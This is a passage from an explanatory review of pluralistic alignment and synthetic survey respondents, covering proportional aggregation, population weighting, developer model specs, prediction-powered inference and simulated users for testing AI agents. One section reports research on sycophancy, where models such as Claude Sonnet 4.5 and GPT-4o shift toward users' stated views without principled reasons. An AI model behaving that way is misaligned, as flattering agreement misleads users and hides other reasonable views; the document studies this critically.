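Comparisons between pairs of answers don't reveal everyone's first choice. Suppose half of one town ranks a pool first, a library second and a park third, and the other half has the reverse order. In a second town, half the residents rank the library first, the pool second and the park third, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both towns. But half of the first town wants the pool most and nobody there puts the library first, while half of the second town wants the library most and nobody there puts the pool first.

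Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. This limit, u, is the smallest share who prefer the answer in any of its pairwise comparisons. People who rank an answer first prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't be larger than u. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its u. In both towns every u is 0.5, so each of the three projects gets a probability of one third. In the first town, that is two-thirds of the share of people who rank the pool first. With three answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than two-thirds. With two answers, the method reproduces the population's shares exactly.

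Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. An answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote is called a *Condorcet winner*. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose it while also giving every group its share. They add a setting, β, that moves the model from proportionality toward majority rule as it increases, by making the probabilities proportional to u × exp(βu). In the pool town, yes has a probability of 60% when β is 0 and about 92% when β is 10.

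They tested the proportional method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With β at 0, people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one 60% of the time, and each film got at least 49% of its proportional share. RLHF's recommendations won 78% of these comparisons, but some films that people ranked first got no share. The proportional method was also harder to manipulate. A group that misreported its rankings raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under the proportional method with β at 1.

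So proportionality means that users more often get a film they like less. A recommender that knew each user's taste could avoid many of these mismatches.

The method's results for language models are less clear. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about favorite colors, with 1,000 simulated people. Even with β at 0, at least one color got only 9% of its proportional share. On a set of ordinary requests, where GPT-4.1 simulated people who wanted different levels of expertise, the method represented those people only slightly better than standard training did (0.143 compared with 0.132).

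The axioms also apply to any set of answers, whether people are choosing a film or judging a fact. The antibiotics example has two options, so the method would give the false answer 30% of the time. A developer who wanted to use the method would first have to separate questions of preference from questions of fact, and the axioms don't help with that.

### Which population, and with what weights?

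A developer who limits mirroring to questions of value still has to choose which population to mirror. For example, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians put a strong economy above a good democracy. An equal mix of the two countries would give 62%, which matches neither country. Mirroring the user's own country would avoid this, but assistants would then tend to repeat the local majority's view.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, raise two further objections. Opinions change over time, so a model can go out of date. Existing inequalities also shape opinions, so a model that copies the shares of answers copies those inequalities. In the pool town, for example, some residents may sincerely oppose the pool partly because an earlier lack of pools kept them from learning to swim.

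Ratto and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view that some people in fields such as medicine and law have more power than others to decide what counts as valid. They propose *position-weighted aggregation*, which weights views by expertise, fairness or institutional role as well as by how common they are. The system would also tell users which groups and data contributed to an answer, and could let them choose the population.

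Suppose 20 of the town's 100 residents have nowhere else to swim, and 18 of them want the pool, compared with 42 of the other 80. If the views of those 20 get double weight, support rises from 60% to 65%. There may be good reasons to weight them this way, but 65% is no longer the share of residents who want the pool. Ratto and colleagues accept that setting the weights is a policy choice, not a statistical one, and they have not yet tested their proposal. They answer the objection about inequality by giving up the claim to mirror a population, so it matters who sets the weights and whether users can see them.

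### Agreement with every user

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to judging pluralism by the overall mix of answers at all. Users see one reply at a time, and that reply depends on what they have just said. Models trained on human feedback tend toward *sycophancy*, or agreeing with the user's stated view.

In the pool town, an assistant that agreed with everybody would say yes to the 60 residents who want the pool and no to the 40 who don't. Its answers would match the town's shares exactly, with a total variation distance of 0, but no resident would hear an opinion different from their own.

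Distributional pluralism can be partly defended because its definition applies to each prompt separately, and "I want the pool. Do you?" is a different prompt from "Do you want the pool?" An assistant that always says yes to the first would fail the definition unless the whole population would also say yes to it. Tests based on survey questions don't detect this failure because their prompts don't include a user's opinion. But an assistant that passed a test that included such opinions would still give each user only one answer drawn from the population's distribution.

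Vishwarupe and colleagues think that, within a conversation, an assistant should mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, not because the user insists. They tested a score for this behavior on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 cases) and GPT-4o (100 cases). Both models tended to shift toward the user and seldom revised their position for principled reasons. The test was small and newer models have replaced both, so it is weak evidence about current assistants. The argument doesn't depend on the test, because the pool example shows that the overall mix of answers can be right while every conversation is one-sided.

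### Separating the objective from the people

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, finds that studies often confuse what a model should do with whose views it should use. The survey separates the *objective*, which is one of the three kinds of pluralism, from the *human reference*, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A claim that a model is pluralistic must specify both to be testable.

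One of their examples shows why the reference matters. Two groups are equal in size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right, but its total variation distance is 0.6 for each group.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some papers fit more than one category, so there are 38 entries in total.

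| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The counts depend on the search and its strict criteria. Still, Overton pluralism has the fewest papers, even though it seems the best fit for contested questions. None of these papers examined which views particular countries or groups consider reasonable.

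One reason may be that it is harder to measure. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures. *Coverage* is the share of people's views that the model presents, and *validity* is the share of the presented views that people hold. If residents hold four views about the pool and the assistant lists three, two of which residents hold, coverage is 50% and validity is 67%. Both measures are necessary because an assistant could raise its coverage just by listing more views, including some that nobody holds.

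Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A system that estimates public opinion should keep the real proportions, while a tool for public debate may deliberately give more space to neglected arguments. They ask researchers to state whether a system is estimating the human distribution or changing it on purpose. The case for mirroring therefore needs a further argument, because even a perfect estimate of public opinion doesn't establish that an assistant should repeat it as its own.

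### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles they want their assistants to follow, and these fit calibrated answers better than mirrored ones. OpenAI reorganized its principles in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Honesty now means that a model is truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that told 30% of its users that antibiotics kill viruses would break this rule, even if that share matched public belief.

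OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On a contested question, that favors explaining the options over giving each user a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what a person really wants, or what a future society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". An assistant that secretly reweighted public opinion in its answers would come close to doing this. Mowshowitz considers the new Model Spec similar in practice to the old one, and contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

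Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants its assistant Claude to be honest and to avoid deceptive actions. If Claude presented a randomly drawn opinion as its own considered view, it would mislead the user about where the opinion came from. If the user asked it to play a random voter, it could give the same answer without deceiving anyone.

People rarely seem to ask an assistant directly for a political verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Some may not have asked for a recommendation because they expected Claude to decline.

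## Which standard fits which use, and how can human data correct the output?

Which standard a simulation should meet depends on what someone will calculate from it. The table lists six common uses.

| Use | What must be right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating an average or a share | The average, or the share of people who give the answer | Put the same question to a human sample |
| Filling in one person's missing answer | The probability of each answer for that person | Hide answers that people did give, then apply a proper scoring rule |
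| Estimating a relationship between variables | How the variables vary together, which depends on the joint distribution | Calculate the same coefficient or odds ratio from human answers |
| Forecasting an experiment's effect | The difference between the groups' average answers | Use experiments the model can't have read about, including some that found no effect |
| Seeding a social simulation | The joint distribution at the start, and how people react to one another | Compare the start with a survey and the later course with real events |
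| Testing a product or AI system | The result across the whole range of users | Have real users do the same tasks |

### Averages and missing answers

An average is the easiest target to match, because a simulation can get it right even if every simulated person gives the mean answer. That simulation would be useless for estimating what share of people are strongly opposed.

The right output for a missing answer depends on how it will be used. A shop deciding whether to send one customer an offer needs a probability. A statistician completing a table for other analysts needs several random draws, for the reasons Rubin gave for multiple imputation. Researchers can test both outputs by hiding known answers, but only for people who chose to answer, and those who skipped the question may differ. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) discusses this problem,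 and Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* that language models may make it worse than ordinary imputation does.

The task force also suggests that researchers who publish totals check how well they match human distributions, and that those who publish individual-level data check the accuracy for each respondent. The second check suits readers who want to look up individuals, but not analysts who want to calculate correlations.

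### Relationships and experiments

Suppose a researcher simulates two answers, Y and Z, from a profile X. The covariance, which measures how the two answers vary together, has two parts:

Cov(Y, Z) = Cov(E[Y|X], E[Z|X]) + E[Cov(Y, Z|X)].

The best predictions from the profile include only the first part. Suppose half of the parents and half of the other residents in the pool town accept the higher tax, and 36 residents both want the pool and accept the tax. If the opinions were unrelated, only 30 would. When the profile records only whether people have children, everyone's predicted chance of accepting the tax is 50%, so the predictions show no link between the two opinions.

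The link between a simulated answer and a profile item is easier to get right. Calibrated forecasts put support for the pool at 90% among parents and 15% among non-parents. This 75-point difference is correct, even though the forecasts vary less than real answers.

In an experiment, errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. If a model overstates support for the pool by 15 points whichever of two leaflets people read, it still gets the difference between the leaflets right. A model can also predict individuals well and miss the effect. If one leaflet produces 57.5% support and the other 62.5%, the choice of leaflet explains only about 0.3% of the variance in people's answers. A model that leaves out the leaflet therefore loses almost no accuracy, but it predicts no difference between the leaflets.

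Researchers therefore have to test forecasts of effects directly. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which has links to a vendor of synthetic research, matches eleven tests to particular uses. One evaluates forecasts of effects by checking whether an intervention changes synthetic and human answers in similar ways.

### Social simulations

In a social simulation, simulated people influence one another over many steps, and a lack of variety at the start can reverse the result. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example about riots that also works for a petition. Suppose each of the town's 100 residents will sign a petition for the pool once a certain number of others have signed, and this number is different for each resident, from 0 to 99. The first resident signs unprompted, the second follows, and eventually everyone signs. If every simulated resident has the average number,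 49.5, nobody signs.

Even a nearly perfect match may not be enough. If the resident who would sign after one other person waits for two instead, the petition stops at one signature. Someone who uses a silicon sample to start such a simulation therefore needs to match the variety of the population and check how much the outcome changes when the starting answers change slightly. Comparing the simulation with one real petition would be a weak test, because a small accident could have changed that petition's outcome too.

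### Correcting an average with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a model's predictions for many people with human answers from a few of them:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) for the people surveyed.

Suppose the pool town is a city of 100,000 with the same proportions. Parents make up 60% of residents, and 90% of them want a pool, compared with 15% of other residents, so true support is 60%. A model wrongly gives each parent a 95% chance of saying yes and everyone else a 45% chance.

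1. The average prediction for the city is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%.
2. The researcher surveys 100 residents at random. By chance only 54 are parents, and 56 of the 100 say yes.
3. The model's average prediction for the same 100 people is 72%, so its mean error is 56 − 72 = −16 points.
4. The corrected estimate is 75 − 16 = 59%.

The survey alone would have given 56% and the model alone 75%. The human answers remove the model's bias, while the predictions make up for the shortage of parents in the sample. Pollsters could also correct for that shortage here by giving parents more weight, but this becomes difficult when many characteristics matter at once.

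Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain when the method improves precision. With N predictions f(X) and n human answers Y, the variance of the estimate is about

Var(f(X))/N + Var(Y − f(X))/n.

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second depends on how much the prediction errors vary from person to person, so a constant error adds nothing to it. The table applies this to the city.

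| What the model supplies for each resident | Model's own estimate of support | Variance of the errors | 100 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.24 | 100 |
| The biased probabilities, 95% and 45% | 75% | 0.12 | 200 |
| Accurate probabilities, 90% and 15% | 60% | 0.105 | 229 |
| One random draw from the accurate probabilities | 60% | 0.21 | 114 |

The random draws match the city's answers perfectly, but they help much less than probabilities that are off by 15 points on average. This is because the randomness that gives a simulated population its realistic spread only adds noise to this calculation.

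When the profile is weak, the noise in random draws can make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. If the profile explains 10% of the variance, the best predictions make 100 interviews as precise as 111, but random draws make them only as precise as 56. A researcher can prevent this loss by multiplying every prediction by a weight λ, chosen partly from the human answers. With the best weight, n interviews are as precise as n/(1 − r²) interviews alone, where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. Shrinking or stretching all the predictions around their average by the same factor then doesn't change the precision. The random draws in this example would get a weight of 0.1 and make 100 interviews as precise as 101.

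So the method works better when predictions rank people correctly, whatever their spread. It also leaves the simulated people unchanged. Subtracting 16 points from every prediction in the city would put support at 79% among parents and 29% among the others. These figures average to a good estimate of 59%, but true support is 90% among parents and 15% among the others. Estimating parents' support requires a separate correction based on the parents in the sample, and another question would need its own correction.

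The people surveyed must also represent the population. If residents who want the pool are more likely to answer surveys, the correction makes the estimate too high, and adding more predictions won't fix that. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number of interviews needed depends on the response rate, the subgroup and how much the answers vary, among other things.

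### How much do language models add?

The gains have been small so far. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 questions from a US health survey. For the large file of people without answers, they used about three million records from the American Community Survey, which gives people's age, education, income and similar details. The table shows how many more interviews would have improved the precision of an estimated average by the same amount.

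| Source of the predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models trained on other people in the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Adding the best language model's predictions to 1,000 interviews about opinions would be roughly equivalent to having 1,028 interviews. Gains for regression coefficients were mostly smaller, because a prediction can capture how healthy people are without capturing how health differs by education after adjusting for age.

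The limit on how much digital twins can reduce the required sample size applies here too. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of people needed by a fraction of about R².

Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers for a statistical model to learn from. GPT-5 mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real ratings. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000.

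### Training the model or correcting the estimate

Human answers can also improve the model itself, so a researcher who has only a few must decide where to use them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on three questions. One asked Americans what they had eaten in the past day, and the other two came from Pew polls about living standards and the Supreme Court. The study used four fairly small models and 100 human answers for each correction. The table gives averages over the three questions.

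| How the model produced its answers | Error before correction | Error after correction with the best λ | Gain in effective sample size, λ = 1 | Gain with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographics | 56% | 4.3% | −32% | 4.0% |
| From a description based on the person's past answers | 51% | 5.4% | −36% | 6.9% |
| After training on earlier rounds of the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | −37% | 1.7% |
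| After training on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | −43% | 1.3% |

Without correction, all four methods did worse on average than a crude baseline that used people's previous answers for diet and random answers for the polls, and had an error of 24%. When the predictions were given full weight, the corrected estimates were less precise than estimates from the 100 human answers alone, as the variance formula implies for noisy or badly scaled predictions.

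Choosing λ from the data solved that problem, mostly by reducing the model's influence. On average, λ was only about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The low errors after correction are therefore mainly due to the 100 people's answers, which would have given an unbiased estimate without any model. The model improved precision, by 14% for diet and less for the other two topics.

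In a second experiment, Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers about diet between training a model and correcting its output. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model makes unusually small errors on answers it was trained on. The error was lowest when 20% of the answers went to training and 80% to correction. It averaged 1.2% when training got at most 20% of the answers and 3.0% when training got at least 60%.

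More training increased the gain in precision, but only from about 0.3% to 1.2%. That gain must be relative to the answers left for correction, since 200 answers and a slightly better model could hardly give a more precise estimate than 1,000 answers. A researcher who wants only this one average should therefore use nearly all the answers to estimate it directly. Training makes more sense if the model will also answer other questions, in which case Krsteski and colleagues recommend training on all the available answers.

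Wei and Zhu describe cross-fitting as a way to reduce the conflict. The researcher divides the human answers into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the answers in the part left out. This is repeated until every answer has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

Krsteski and colleagues also checked whether a correction for the whole population helps subgroups. Shifting every simulated answer by the same amount reduced the error in six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

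When a survey has several questions, researchers must also decide how many people should answer each one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to decide this before anyone has answered. To minimize the total variance, the number of people answering each question should be proportional to the standard deviation of the model's errors on it. A question with twice the standard deviation should get twice as many people, even if the model's average error on it is zero.

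### Testing AI agents on simulated users

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, serve many kinds of users. If an agent succeeds with 80% of patient customers and 40% of impatient ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its overall success rate is 60%, but tests with only patient simulated customers would put it at 80%. The developer needs simulated customers who vary as real ones do, but doesn't need to predict what any particular customer will type.

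Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. An AI agent handles the customer's request, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a high of 77.8%. The table shows how one simulator, GPT-4o, differed from people.

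| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, which made the agent's job easier. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such differences by giving GPT-5 mini a more realistic prompt. Some behaviors became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

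The study's scores compare average rates of behavior. A population in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages would get the same politeness score as one in which 15% of customers are always polite and the rest never are. The study shows that simulated customers behave differently on average, but its scores don't measure how much the customers differ from one another.

Even a correct success rate may not describe what users experience. Of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, people judged 71% successful. Of those it marked as successes, people judged a third unsuccessful or only partly successful.

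In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

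This difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. The agent succeeded with 31% of the Americans on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and with 39% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. The gap averaged 15 points across the six difficulty levels. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the same five runs determined both a task's difficulty level and its simulated success rate. If the agent failed a task five times through bad luck, it would also do better in five new simulated runs.

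Seshadri and colleagues call the gap a calibration error, and Zhou and colleagues use a similar measure. Both measures compare success rates for groups of tasks, so they test how well simulations match overall results. Neither team asked a simulator for the probability that a particular conversation would succeed.

The simulated success rates also matched some groups of users better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the average gap from the simulated rates was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. The success rate also varied with the model that simulated the customer, ranging from 67% to 76% across four models on all 115 shopping tasks.

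Training simulators on human behavior may improve realism more than using stronger assistants. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way came close to real users on τ-bench in its reactions to the agent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a small trained simulator behaved more like real users than leading general-purpose models. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) proposes measuring variety by describing the behavior in each real and simulated conversation and comparing the two distributions.

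Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Developers could then correct the simulated success rate on all tasks the same way as in a survey, by adding the average difference (human minus simulated) in success on the smaller set.

### What professional bodies require

AAPOR changed its rules for members in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines research participants as human beings, which excludes simulated respondents. Members should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". When they publish results, they must explain how any AI-generated responses were produced, give the number of human responses, and state where in the process researchers checked the AI's output. If a sample combines people and simulations, the description must make this clear. The code doesn't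 require a specific level of accuracy.

The International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar have an international code for market researchers, which defines synthetic data as information generated to replicate the characteristics of real-world data (ICC/Esomar, 2025). Under the code, researchers are responsible for their work whatever technology they use. If they use a synthetic persona to collect data from people, they must tell those people at the beginning.

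Rothschild and colleagues, members of an AAPOR task force who speak only for themselves, give more practical advice. They consider simulated responses least risky for finding faults in a questionnaire before people see it, riskier for filling in missing answers, and riskiest for replacing human respondents. Suchecki and Florès also see a possible use in testing questions and in comparing broad segments of a population, but the wrongly chosen target groups in Chen and colleagues' study are a reason for caution about such comparisons. When simulated responses do replace respondents, Rothschild and colleagues recommend still surveying some people, so that researchers can check the simulated distributions of answers and correlations between questions against human data.
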